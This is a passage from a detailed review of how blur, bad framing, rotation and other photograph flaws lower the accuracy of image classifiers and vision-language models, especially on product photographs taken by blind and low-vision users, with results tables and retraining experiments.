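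Nearly 6,000 workers sent in 95,824 images for ObjectNet. Barbu and colleagues removed about half, often because the worker had photographed a screen instead of a real object, and kept 50,000 images of 313 kinds of object. Workers also had to confirm that each photograph was not too blurry, so ObjectNet tests the effects of viewpoint and background but is of little use for measuring the effect of blur. ObjectNet also uses "rotation" to mean the position of the object, whereas VizWiz uses it for the whole picture.

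Barbu and colleagues tested six well-known ImageNet-trained models on the 113 categories that the two collections share. Accuracy was 40 to 45 points lower than on the same categories in ImageNet. Seven people who listed the objects in the scenes were correct about 95% of the time.

That fall is at least as large as the one on VizWiz. When Bafghi and Gurari ran their models on both tests, accuracy averaged 3.4 points higher on the blind people's photographs. The tests use different categories, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that photographs can be very hard for these models without being blurred or badly aimed.

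Barbu and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy to the random rooms, rotations and angles. For one model, ResNet-152, they report that accuracy differed by about 15 points between the best and worst background, 20 between rotations and 15 between camera angles. When they selected only the favourable conditions, accuracy returned to nearly its ImageNet level.

This analysis probably exaggerates the effects. Barbu and colleagues ranked the conditions from best to worst separately for each category, then averaged the results at each rank across categories. Each category has about 160 images, or about 40 per background and three per rotation. With so few images, some backgrounds will score well above others by chance, and ranking puts those high scores together at the top. Even if backgrounds made no difference, the best and worst would probably differ by 10 points or more. Comparing the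 same backgrounds across all categories, such as all kitchens against all bedrooms, would avoid this problem for backgrounds that affect every object in the same way.

Another objection, introduced earlier, is that the models had to name one object in a whole scene. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, drew boxes around the labelled objects in all 18,574 images of the shared categories and gave the models only the contents of the boxes. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than in the published results. Borji could not obtain the original code, so he also used his own to test the models on both whole scenes and boxed objects. In that comparison, the boxes raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points. The published whole-scene scores were higher than his, possibly because Barbu and colleagues had averaged over several altered copies of each test image.

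For bananas, accuracy rose from 27% in whole scenes to 70% with the boxes. The photographs were the same, so the lighting, focus and angle had not changed.

Cropping still left a large gap. Borji estimates that even a gain of 30 points on the published results would leave accuracy at least 15 points below accuracy on ImageNet. This comparison slightly understates the gap, because the ImageNet scores come from uncropped images and would presumably have risen with boxes too. Scores on whole scenes may also be closer to what users experience, since someone who points a phone at a kitchen counter does not draw a box first.

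Some of the remaining errors stem from the labels or the photographs rather than the models. Borji found wrong labels, objects mostly hidden by the hand that held them, a printer too dimly lit to make out, and containers that a person could identify only by reading the text on them. He did not count these cases. The images that were easy or hard for ResNet-152 also looked easy or hard to him, which suggests that some of the same pictures are difficult for both models and people.

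Barbu and colleagues made one attempt to see whether more varied training photographs would help. They retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some ObjectNet images and tested it on others:

| ObjectNet training images per category | Accuracy on the shared categories |
|---|---|
| None | 29% |
| 8 | 39% |
| 16 | 45% |
| 64 | 50% |

They consider these gains small because eight images per category had raised accuracy by about 37 points on average in an earlier study of 11 other datasets. Still, a rise from 29% to 50% is considerable. The experiment is also a weak test of the causal claim, because only the last layer changed and the earlier layers still extracted the features they had learned from ImageNet. A network that saw varied viewpoints from the beginning might learn different features.

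### Why CLIP does worse on blind users' photographs

CLIP is closer to current systems, because it learned from image-text pairs gathered from the web and many later models use it as a component. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with the written name of each candidate object and picks the closest match. Massiceti and colleagues tested 25 versions of CLIP this way on two collections by blind and low-vision people, VizWiz-Classification and ORBIT, and two from the web, COCO and Open Images. For ORBIT, 67 people filmed 486 of their own things with their phones.

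Accuracy averaged 15 points lower on the blind users' images. The gap ranged from 6.7 points for the best version to 22.8 for the worst.

In ORBIT videos that show an object alone, CLIP recognised everyday objects 58.9% of the time, but objects that only blind or low-vision people use, such as guide canes, only 36.5%. Massiceti and colleagues searched the captions of three large web datasets and found that disability objects, a wider group that includes dog leads, appeared 16 to 17 times less often than everyday ones, after allowing for the number of search terms. This shortage in the training data is unrelated to the quality of the photographs.

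Having five images of each candidate object to compare against raised accuracy considerably, to 86.2% on disability objects and 88.3% on everyday objects. When the objects appeared among other items, which made them harder to pick out, accuracy was only 54.5% and 69.1%, respectively.

CLIP was also 7.1 points less accurate when the candidate names gave an object's material ("plastic cup") instead of its colour. Untidy labels may account for some of the 15 points in the main comparison, because COCO's names are short and standard, while ORBIT's labels are the users' own words, including "my braille displat" and "migenta marker".

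Because some flaws occur together, Massiceti and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates how much each flaw changes the chance of a correct answer while holding the other recorded flaws constant. The table gives the average effect over the 25 versions.

| Flaw | Effect in ORBIT | Effect in VizWiz |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | −11 points | −1 point |
| Rotation or viewpoint | −9 points | −8 points |
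| Obstruction | −9 points | −14 points |
| Poor lighting | −23 points | −3 (too bright), −5 (too dark) |
| Bad framing | +4 points | −1 point |

Bad framing has a positive effect in ORBIT because the badly framed pictures tend to be close-ups, which are easier to recognise. People began filming with the phone close to the object and then moved back.

In VizWiz, as with the ImageNet models, rotation and obstruction lower performance most and blur has little effect. The two results are only partly independent because they come from the same images. In ORBIT, blur lowers performance by 11 points. One likely reason is that ORBIT had no caption filter, so it could include frames that nobody could have used on their own to name the object.

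The ORBIT estimates are less certain than a sample of 93,698 frames would normally imply, because many frames come from the same video and the regression treats them as independent. Poor lighting affects about 4% of the frames. If these come from a few dim rooms, the 23-point effect could partly reflect the objects in those rooms rather than the lighting.

Multiplying each flaw's effect by its frequency gives a rough estimate of how much it lowers CLIP's average accuracy. Together, the flaws lower it by about 3 points in VizWiz and about 5 in ORBIT. Objects that only blind people use appear in about 8% of the ORBIT frames and in none of the VizWiz-Classification images. The regression estimates that CLIP is 29 points less accurate on these objects, which lowers its ORBIT average by about another 2 points. These effects together explain less than half of the 15-point gap, and the share is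 smaller still if COCO and Open Images also contain flawed photographs, as they presumably do. The rest must come from factors the regression did not record, such as the choice of everyday objects, their surroundings and the labels.

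## Vision-language models on flawed photographs

Current VLMs were trained on far more images than ImageNet and COCO contain, and they can both name objects and read text. Garg and colleagues tested the four VLMs that captioned the can of kidney beans on many more photographs that blind people had taken of household products. The best models made very few errors on clean photographs and many on flawed ones.

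### What blind users need from a caption

In March 2025, Garg and colleagues surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States who used AI tools to describe images. About three quarters used the tools at least once a week to identify products such as food, toiletries and cleaning supplies. Roughly two thirds relied mostly or entirely on AI to read food labels. More than 45% did so for medicine labels, although several of the tools warn against it.

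Two thirds of those who answered the question said taking a good photograph was the hardest part, and most people needed two or three attempts. They thought bad framing and blur harmed captions most and rotation least. Their most common complaint was that accurate captions left out critical details, such as the exact brand or variety. Some errors were dangerous, such as when one tool described canned pears as peaches to a person whose husband is very allergic to peaches. More than half of the respondents rarely or never checked a product caption with a sighted person.

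The respondents all used screen readers and AI tools, and more than 80% had a university degree, so they don't represent blind people in general. They could also report only the errors they noticed. The survey mainly served to set the standard for the second half of the study, in which a caption had to include the product, brand and variety.

### 1,859 photographs of products

Garg and colleagues started with 23,431 VizWiz photographs and kept the recognisable ones that contained text. They counted a photograph as clean if at least four of the five workers saw no flaws and no single flaw had more than one vote. They counted it as flawed if at least four workers agreed on a flaw. Four researchers then selected the photographs that showed a single packaged product, leaving out books, clothing and other things whose identity they could not easily verify.

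The researchers recorded each product's details and dropped any photograph whose contents they could not determine. This removed 566 flawed photographs, a third of the flawed ones, and no clean ones, leaving 729 clean and 1,130 flawed photographs.

The four VLMs captioned every photograph using the same prompt, producing 7,436 captions. The researchers judged each one by hand without knowing which model had written it or which flaws the workers had reported. They accepted spelling mistakes and synonyms but rejected a caption that said "grilled chicken" for fried chicken. On a shared sample of 200 captions, their agreement was 0.859, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what would be expected by chance. Standard automatic scores would have taken much less work, but they mostly measure overlap in wording and can be high even when a caption names the wrong flavour.

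| Photographs | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| All flawed | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Bad framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Blur and bad framing | 242 | 71.1% | 67.8% | 36.4% | 35.5% |
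| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% | 18.7% |
| Bad framing and rotation | 146 | 77.4% | 70.5% | 47.3% | 28.1% |
| All three | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |

The remaining 87 flawed photographs have other flaws, such as poor light, or other combinations.

For the ImageNet classifiers that Bafghi and Gurari tested, most of the fall in accuracy occurred even on blind people's clean photographs. GPT-4.1, by contrast, identified 98.5% of the products in clean photographs, so nearly all of its errors were on flawed ones. It did so well on clean photographs partly because the scenes were easier, with one object and a printed label. The test did not cover cluttered worktops or things without packaging.

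The 24-point gap for GPT-4.1 is between two extremes. Neither group includes photographs whose most-voted flaw got only two or three votes, and 59% of the flawed photographs have more than one flaw. A single mild flaw would probably make a smaller difference. But blind users also take photographs like the 566 that the researchers could not settle, and a model is presumably wrong more often on those.

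The products in the two groups also differ somewhat, but this doesn't explain the gap. Large panels of text, such as nutrition labels, appear in 12% of the flawed photographs and 5% of the clean ones, and a picture of the back of a box may not show the brand. Among flat-labelled products without such panels, GPT-4.1's accuracy still fell from 98.3% on clean photographs to 73.9% on flawed ones.

When bad framing cuts off part of a product's name, the models guess the rest. In one photograph, GPT-4.1 and Gemini filled in the missing letters on a bag of Tide Pods. Another showed a blue box of Sprite Zero with "Zero" in view but not "Sprite". Three models identified it as Pepsi and GPT-4.1 as Dr Pepper.

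### What an 88% fall in the odds means

Garg and colleagues used logistic regression to separate the effects of the flaws. Blur reduced the odds of a correct caption by 88.3%, bad framing by 84.5% and rotation by 79.5%. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so these are not losses of 80 or 90 percentage points in accuracy.

Take GPT-4.1 and a photograph with no flaws, a flat label and no large panel of text. The regression gives the logarithm of the odds as 3.64:

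odds = e^3.64 ≈ 38, so accuracy = 38 / 39 ≈ 97%

Blur subtracts 2.14 from the logarithm:

odds = e^(3.64 − 2.14) = e^1.50 ≈ 4.5, so accuracy = 4.5 / 5.5 ≈ 82%

The odds have fallen by 88%, but accuracy has fallen by about 16 points before rounding. For Llama, the same regression gives a slightly smaller fall in the odds, 85%, but a larger fall in accuracy, from about 87% to 49%. This is because Llama starts closer to 50% accuracy, where a given change in the odds changes accuracy much more.

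This regression pools the captions of all four models and treats them as independent, although a photograph that is hard for one model is likely to be hard for the others. Its estimates are therefore less certain than they appear. Garg and colleagues also fitted a separate regression for each model, which avoids this problem. For GPT-4.1, the estimate falls from about 98% to 79% with blur, and the table's figure is similar at 78.3%.

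Two flaws together do less harm than their separate effects would predict. In the regression for GPT-4.1 alone, accuracy is about 79% with blur, 83% with bad framing and 70% with both. If the second flaw reduced the odds of a correct answer as much as it does in an otherwise clean photograph, accuracy with both would be 24%. Garg and colleagues suggest that further damage matters little once a photograph is bad enough, but a model that is right 70% of the time could still do much worse. The selection of photographs may partly explain the result, because the researchers were less likely to be able to identify the product in a picture with two severe flaws. The pictures with both flaws that remain may therefore have milder versions of each.

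### Why the study can't identify the cause

Garg and colleagues did not test their hypothesis that the models never learned to handle blur. Testing it would require models that differ only in their training images, but the four VLMs also differ in size and architecture. The hypothesis is also too strong for GPT-4.1, which was right on 78% of the photographs whose only flaw was blur.

Comparing the models does help test one rival explanation, that the flaws destroyed the information. All four models received the same photographs. On those with only blur, GPT-4.1 was right 29 percentage points more often than Llama, so many of the photographs Llama got wrong must have contained enough information for another model to answer correctly. Rotation is an even clearer case. Llama and Molmo are about equally accurate on clean photographs, but on rotated ones Llama scored 70.9% and Molmo 34.5%. Both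 figures are rough because they come from only 55 photographs, but the difference is far too large to be chance.

These differences must come from something about the models, and training images and compression are among the possible causes. Garg and colleagues stored each of Llama's and Molmo's internal numbers in four bits so that the models would fit on their computers. They cite earlier work that found little loss from this, but Erol (2026) found in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* that four-bit compression made one small VLM 3 points more sensitive to blur. That experiment used only 100 images, and an effect of this size would explain little of Llama's deficit.

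Molmo is a possible counterexample to the hypothesis. Its training procedure cuts images into overlapping crops, which Garg and colleagues say they would have expected to help with badly framed photographs. Yet Molmo's accuracy fell from 86.8% on clean photographs to 49.6% on those whose only flaw was bad framing, the lowest score of the four models. If training on partial views were enough, Molmo should have done better. The result is not decisive, however, because overlapping crops together still show the model the whole object, whereas a badly framed photograph leaves part of it out.

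Another possible cause is sensitivity to small shifts in framing. Two photographs of Mucinex, a cough medicine, are both blurred and rotated by 90 degrees. In one, half of the "M" is outside the frame, and all four models failed. In the other, the camera had moved very slightly and the whole letter was visible, and three of the four models were right. The missing half matters little to a person who can read the rest of the name. Azulay and Weiss traced a similar sensitivity to network architecture, but one pair of photographs is weak evidence that it explains these failures, especially as the models choose their words partly at random.

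### When degraded images raise the score

Other researchers have found that flaws do little harm or even help. In *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025) added noise, two kinds of blur, snow and fog to the images in several standard tests, then gave the tests to three fairly small VLMs. On MathVista, which tests mathematical reasoning about pictures, LLaVA-1.5 scored 23.3% with the original images and about one point more on average with degraded ones. LLaVA-1.6's score rose from 26.5% to 30.7% when the images had artificial fog.

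Xing and colleagues suggest that degrading an image can make a model focus on the relevant part of it. They measured how widely LLaVA-1.5 spread its attention, the weight it gives each part of the image, and found that the attention narrowed as the flaws grew worse. This fits their explanation but doesn't show that the narrower attention produced the right answers.

The detailed results make the paradox look weaker. The gains are mostly small, and they come from models that already did badly on MathVista. All five degraded versions also share one clean score as their baseline, so if that score happened to be low, every version would appear to help. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, by far the most accurate of the three on MathVista, did not gain from any of the five degradations on any of the tests. Its MathVista score stayed at 61.6% with fog and fell by 4 to 9 points with the other four.

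All three models got worse at reading text, a very different result from the one for reasoning. On TextVQA, which asks about words in photographs, Qwen's score dropped from 77.9% to 61.4% with motion blur and to 54.2% with defocus blur.

Xing and colleagues then ran deblurring software on the images before giving them to the model. For motion blur, this raised Qwen's score to 70.3%, recovering more than half of the loss. The blurred images therefore still held some information about the letters, at least enough for the software to use with its built-in information about what sharp images look like. For defocus blur, the software made no difference, which could mean that the blur had destroyed the text or that the software was not good enough to recover it.

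### Mild distortions that do more harm than severe ones

Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 open-weight VLMs in *VLM-RobustBench*. They altered images in 49 ways, most at three strengths. Their main results are averages across nine of the models on two multiple-choice tests. MMBench contains mostly questions about what is in a picture, and MMMU-Pro contains university-level questions that come with images.

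How bad an image looked to a person was a poor predictor of how much it lowered a model's accuracy. On MMBench, severe darkening lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, while mild glass blur, which scrambles pixels over short distances as frosted glass would, lowered it by 8.1. Severe resampling lowered some models' accuracy by up to 34 points. Saxena and colleagues think the architecture is the reason. Most VLMs cut an image into small square patches, and distortions that move pixels around may break up the patterns that the model has learned to recognize within a patch, whereas darkening leaves those patterns in place. They did not test this explanation by changing the architecture.

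Two of the results need some caution. Glass blur did the most harm at its mildest setting and less at the stronger ones, so the software's strength settings may be in the wrong order for this distortion. Turning images upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points, and mirroring them by 6.9, but the questions and accepted answers stayed the same. If a question asks which object is on the left, mirroring the picture changes the correct answer, and a model that answers correctly for the new picture is marked wrong.

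Saxena and colleagues also ran both tests with no images at all. They define visual gain as the accuracy that the pictures add:

visual gain = accuracy with clean images − accuracy with no image

Visual gain, the difference in accuracy with and without images, averaged 46.7 points on MMBench (about 88% with images and 41% without) but only 11.9 points on MMMU-Pro. Even a completely unreadable image should therefore lower accuracy on MMMU-Pro by only about 12 points, unless it misleads the model. Small losses on such a test are weak evidence that a model copes well with flaws. Qwen3-VL-4B, which had the lowest visual gain of the nine models on MMMU-Pro (7.1 points), scored slightly higher there on average with altered images than with the originals.

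### How the task changes the result

These studies disagree less once one looks at what counts as a correct answer.

| Test | Models | What counts as correct | Loss with blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, blur only | GPT-4.1; Llama 3.2 90B | Product, brand and variety, in the model's own words | 20 points; 36 points |
| TextVQA, in Xing and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | The text asked about | 24 points (defocus) |
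| MMBench, in Saxena and colleagues | Average of nine open models | One of several options | 8 points (mild glass blur) |
| ScienceQA questions with images, in Xing and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | One of several options | 4 points (defocus) |
| Everyday scenes, in Erol | Two small models | Any loose match with the expected answer | 3 points (mild) |

The kinds and strengths of blur differ, so the table cannot give an exact ranking. But the large losses all come from tasks that require reading, which depends on the fine detail that blur removes first. This also helps explain why the ImageNet classifiers lost only 6 points to blur on average. They had to name an object such as a bottle, whose outline survives a good deal of blur.

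Vision-language models can use context to infer some of the details that blur removes. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) blurred parts of scientific figures and scored the models' descriptions. The best models lost 8 to 10 points when nothing else in the figure revealed the blurred part, but only 1 to 3 when they could infer it. Product labels contain both kinds of detail. Part of a familiar logo is enough to suggest the brand, but the rest of the can may not show whether the beans are low in salt.

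The answer format matters too. On a multiple-choice question, a model that can see only the general scene may be able to rule out the wrong answers. It has no options to rule out when it has to write "light red kidney beans" itself, and strict marking penalizes every missing detail. Llama described a blurred box of Chewy Lemonhead & Friends as lemon candy by "Lemon Head", and Garg and colleagues marked it wrong. Under Erol's scoring for captions, sharing a single word with the reference would have been enough.

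Llama's answer might be enough for a blind person who wants to know whether something is edible, but a person with an allergy needs an answer that meets the strict standard. The figures from Garg and colleagues are therefore the most relevant of these for reading labels, but they are not a general error rate for VLMs on blurred photographs.

### Photographs from smart glasses

Smart glasses produce flawed photographs because the camera has a wide angle and points wherever the wearer's head does, even though the wearer can usually see the object. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) assembled 7,943 images for *CRAG-MM*, 6,248 of which come from such cameras or imitate their pictures. They asked hired wearers to take about 15% of these under poor conditions, which produced dark, blurred, cut-off, obstructed and rotated pictures. Most of the questions about the images require outside knowledge,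 such as the price of a car in view.

Wang and colleagues score a system by its truthfulness, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so "I don't know" counts as zero. GPT-5 with web search was right on 62.7% of single questions and wrong on 30.5%, for a truthfulness of 32.2%. For the systems based on GPT-5, Gemini and Claude Sonnet, truthfulness fell by up to 46% on low-quality images, though they don't make clear whether this means percentage points or a share of the original score. The best score was 20% on dark images and 24% on obstructed ones.

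The 24% for obstructed images could easily be off by 20 points in either direction, because the whole collection has only 124 such images and these scores use less than a third of the data. The flawed pictures may also show different things from the clean ones, and a wrong answer can come from a failed web search as well as from a misread image.

The system that won a competition on this benchmark had fairly stable scores across the types of flaw, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that models can become more robust. But the scores may have been stable because the system gave no answer to 61% of the single questions. Unanswered questions score zero, which leaves less room for the scores to vary. Declining to answer is still better for a user than giving a confident mistake.

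*SUPERGLASSES* (2026) tests 26 VLMs on 2,422 questions about real smart-glasses images and finds that they fall well short of what smart glasses require. The overall scores don't separate the effect of flawed images from that of hard questions.

### Claude 5.5, GPT-6 and Gemini 3.8

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash date from 2025, and their makers have since replaced them several times. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (Chen, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and 11 open models on greyscale photographs with eight levels of software blur. The models had to choose the object's class from 16 options. The human data used for comparison came from an earlier experiment in which four people with normal vision saw each photograph for a fifth of a second.

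Blur lowered the accuracy of all 14 models. Seven of them, including the three from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lost about as much accuracy as people did, and no model tolerated more blur than people. At one fairly strong level of blur, Gemini was right 61% of the time and people were right 59% of the time. If these seven models were especially vulnerable to blur, they should have lost more accuracy than people. Many of the remaining errors in naming everyday objects may therefore come from blur removing information from the picture. However, people saw each picture only briefly and would probably have done better with more time.

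We can't tell from this result whether the newest models had more blurred images in their training data than earlier ones. The result also doesn't apply to labeling objects, because a model doesn't need to read small text to tell a bear from a bicycle.

In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) tested how well models read fine print, using Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, two Gemini models, two GPT-6 models, and an open Qwen model. They printed random five-character codes at different sizes on plain backgrounds. On a small image, no model needed letters taller than 6 pixels to read them at least half of the time. On an image 8,000 pixels wide, Sonnet needed letters 12 pixels tall, and Gemini 3.8 Flash needed 13 at its default setting.

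The main reason is preprocessing. Claude's service shrinks a 12-megapixel photograph from 4,000 pixels wide to 2,212 before the model receives it. In a separate test with 601 questions about small details in large photographs, Vohra and Xu sent the models enlarged sections along with the whole picture, and accuracy rose by 11 to 15 points for Claude and Gemini. The models themselves were unchanged, so at least that much of the error on these questions came from the way the image reached them. The blind people in the 2025 survey named distance from the object as a serious problem, and the print on a packet held too far from the camera becomes this kind of small detail.

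The companies' models also fail differently. When a detail was lost, Gemini gave a confident wrong answer in 43% to 48% of cases and Claude in 5% to 9%, although both responded about half the time that they could not tell. But with the random codes, the models almost never reported having read text that was far too small. A random code gives a model nothing to guess from, whereas a blue box of soft drinks marked "Zero" suggests several brands.

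Neither study used blind people's own photographs, and neither tested bad framing or a tilted camera. *BRUCE* (2026), which tests Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on corrupted images, uses chemistry and mathematics questions. So these results can't show how far scores on flawed product photographs have risen since GPT-4.1's 75%. The most direct test would be to give current models the same 1,859 photographs, which Garg and colleagues have released. Someone would again have to check the captions by hand. The original VizWiz pictures and the crowdworkers' descriptions have also been public for years, so a newer model may have learned from some of them. A fair test would therefore also need new photographs.

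## Experiments that degrade images by software and retrain the model

Comparing different VLMs can't isolate the effect of their training images, but experiments on a single network can. Researchers test the network on ordinary photographs, use software to add a flaw to the same photographs, and test it again. Only the flaw has changed, so it must have caused any drop in accuracy. They then train the network further on images with that flaw and repeat the tests. If accuracy recovers, the network was able to handle the flaw but had lacked suitable training examples. If it doesn't, the flaw may have destroyed the information the network needs, or the architecture may be unable to use what is left.

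Most of these experiments date from 2016 to 2020 and use image classifiers trained on ImageNet.

### How software blurs a photograph

Software imitates blur with a convolution, which replaces every pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it:

B(x, y) = Σ K(i, j) · S(x − i, y − j)

S is the sharp image and B is the blurred one. K is the kernel, a small grid of weights that add up to 1, and the sum runs over every position (i, j) in the grid. The kernel is a disc of equal weights for an out-of-focus lens, a straight line for an object moving steadily across the picture, and an irregular path for a shaking hand.

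A horizontal line kernel two pixels long turns vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, into a uniform grey, because it averages one black and one white pixel everywhere. If the stripes are 20 pixels wide, the same kernel changes only their edges. It has no effect on horizontal stripes of any width, because it averages pixels of the same colour. A disc-shaped kernel softens stripes of every orientation.

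### Retraining a network on blurred photographs

*Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (Dodge and Karam, 2016) tested four networks on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, degraded by five distortions at various strengths, but left training on low-quality images for future work. Blur and noise lowered accuracy sharply, while reduced contrast and JPEG compression did little harm until they became severe. One network classified a slightly blurred photograph of a Persian cat as a toy poodle. Because all four networks were vulnerable, Dodge and Karam thought that new network designs might be necessary. But all four had learned from the same ImageNet photographs, so a shortage of blurred examples would explain the result equally well.

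Vasiljevic and colleagues did that training later the same year. They used VGG-16, a 16-layer network already trained on ImageNet, and measured top-5 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the correct category is among the network's five best guesses out of 1,000. They resized each test photograph to 384 pixels on its shorter side, then blurred it. Their strongest defocus kernel was a disc with a radius of 8 pixels, which spreads each point over about 4% of the shorter side.

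They then fine-tuned copies of the network on different mixtures of images, with three passes through the training set. The table gives the top-5 accuracy of each copy.

| Images used for fine-tuning | Sharp | Defocus, radius 4 | Defocus, radius 8 | Camera shake | Horizontal motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 90.88% | 81.48% | 60.97% | 69.02% | 83.32% |
| Sharp and defocus of radius 4 | 91.36% | 89.84% | 66.90% | 73.18% | 81.09% |
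| Sharp and defocus of radius 2, 4, 6 and 8 | 90.59% | 89.44% | 87.01% | 80.78% | 80.66% |
| Defocus of radius 8 only | 16.10% | 67.03% | 88.43% | 60.52% | 28.02% |
| Sharp and camera shake | 90.56% | 87.79% | 82.36% | 88.84% | 88.52% |

Strong defocus cost the original network 90.88 − 60.97 = 29.91 points. Fine-tuning on sharp photographs and four strengths of defocus won back 87.01 − 60.97 = 26.04 points:

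share recovered = 26.04 / 29.91 ≈ 87%

Accuracy on sharp photographs fell by only 0.29 points. The architecture had not changed, so it must have been able to handle the blur, and the blurred pictures must have held enough information to put the right category among the top five guesses. Lost information and a faulty architecture can therefore explain at most about 13% of the accuracy lost to blur, at least for this network, task and kind of blur.

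The copy retrained on only sharp and mildly defocused photographs had the same three passes, but it reached only 66.90% on the strongest defocus. Most of the recovery therefore depended on training on stronger blur, rather than on the extra training alone.

The copy fine-tuned only on strongly defocused photographs gives the best evidence for the critics' reasoning, although it reverses their example. It scored 88.43% on those photographs and 16.10% on sharp ones. A sharp photograph contains all the information in its blurred version and more, so lost information can't explain these errors. The network failed on sharp photographs because its fine-tuning didn't include any, so anyone adding flawed photographs to a training set should also keep the clean ones.

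Zhou, Song and Cheung (2017), in *On Classification of Distorted Images with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, recovered less of the lost accuracy, using far less data. They combined defocus, motion blur and noise in each image and fine-tuned only the first three layers of AlexNet on 50,000 photographs, less than 5% of the ImageNet training set. Top-5 error on the distorted images fell from 28.2% to 23.6%, compared with about 20% on clean ones, so fine-tuning recovered a little over half of the loss. The images combined several flaws and most of the network stayed fixed, so the smaller recovery doesn't contradict the result for VGG-16.

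### Image size, deblurring and tasks that need detail

Resizing the images greatly affected how robust VGG-16 appeared to blur. For the figures in the table, Vasiljevic and colleagues resized images to 256 pixels on the shorter side before giving them to the network. When they used 512 pixels instead, which also enlarged the blur, the original network's accuracy on strong defocus fell from 60.97% to 22.52%, while its accuracy on sharp photographs stayed almost the same.

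Vasiljevic and colleagues also tried removing the blur instead of fine-tuning the network. On a subset of the photographs, deblurring software raised the original network's accuracy from 61.57% to 87.00%, about as much as fine-tuning did. But they gave the software the exact blur kernel, which nobody has for a real photograph, and deblurring took about four minutes per image. The test confirms that the blurred images still contained most of the information needed to name the object.

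Recovery was much weaker in semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel to an object or the background. The score, which measures the overlap between the network's regions and the correct ones, fell from 70.0% on sharp images to 23.1% with strong defocus. Fine-tuning raised it only to 43.0%, recovering 42% of the loss. Vasiljevic and colleagues think blur does more fundamental damage here because it smears the boundaries the network has to find. Reading a label also depends on fine detail, so the 87% figure for naming objects is probably too high for the captions that blind users need.

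The original VGG-16 became less certain as the blur increased, spreading its probability over many more categories. Vasiljevic and colleagues suggest that an app could respond by requesting another photograph. A VLM that completes a half-visible brand name from context may show no such uncertainty.

### Does training on one flaw help with another?

In the table, training on camera shake also helped with defocus, raising accuracy on the strongest defocus from 60.97% to 82.36%. Training on defocus helped with camera shake, though less, but every copy trained on defocus did worse than the original on horizontal motion blur. The shape of the kernels probably explains this. A disc removes detail in all directions, while a horizontal line leaves some intact, so a network that has learned to do without fine detail may not use the detail that remains. The shake kernels follow many different paths,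 some nearly straight.

Blur and noise have even less in common, because noise adds fine detail and blur removes it. In *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2017) fine-tuned VGG-16 on blurred images, noisy images or both. The scores below summarise accuracy on 50 ImageNet categories over a range of blur and noise strengths, where 1 means every answer was correct.

| Images used for fine-tuning | Score with noise | Score with blur |
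|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Clean and noisy | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Clean and blurred | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Clean, noisy and blurred | 0.77 | 0.63 |

Training on noisy images barely helped with blurred ones, and training on blurred images slightly lowered the score on noisy ones. A single network trained on both did nearly as well as the two specialists. Dodge and Karam did slightly better by combining three specialised networks, using a small extra network to set the weight of each specialist for each image. That raised the blur score to 0.68 and the noise score to 0.78, but it needed about three times as many parameters.

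Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, compared networks with people on twelve kinds of altered image. Each person saw a photograph for a fifth of a second, followed immediately by a noise pattern that limited further processing in the brain, and then clicked on one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair. Most of the experiments had five or six participants, and together the experiments produced 82,880 trials.

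People and three ordinary ImageNet networks did about equally well on greyscale and recoloured images. People did slightly better on low-contrast images and much better on blurred, rotated and noisy ones. The rotation result fits the VizWiz findings.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained new networks from scratch on distorted images. Each network beat people on the distortion it had learned, which is further evidence that the architecture was adequate and that the distorted images kept enough information to be classified. The comparison favours the networks, since they had trained on the same strengths of distortion used in the test.

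The advantage disappeared when a network was tested on distortions it had not trained on. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise shifts the brightness of every pixel by a random amount. The two look similar to people, but a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise performed close to chance (6.25% with 16 categories) on uniform noise. Networks trained on every distortion except one of these two kinds of noise scored only 11% to 14% on the missing kind, while a network trained directly on that kind scored above 70%.

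Geirhos and colleagues conclude that nobody can train a model on every possible distortion. This is a strong objection to relying on flaws added by software for general robustness, but it matters less for the photographs that blind people take. These have a short list of common flaws, and one network in the same experiments did well on all eight distortions it was trained on. However, each flaw comes in many forms. Defocus and motion blur, for example, are both kinds of blur, but some networks that improved on defocus got worse on motion blur.

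### ImageNet-C and training on variety

These failures led researchers to test networks on flaws missing from their training photographs. For this purpose, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions, each at five strengths, to ImageNet's test photographs. The corruptions include three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, weather effects such as fog and snow, and digital defects such as JPEG compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions, because a good score would then be weak evidence that a network can handle unfamiliar ones.

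Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet:

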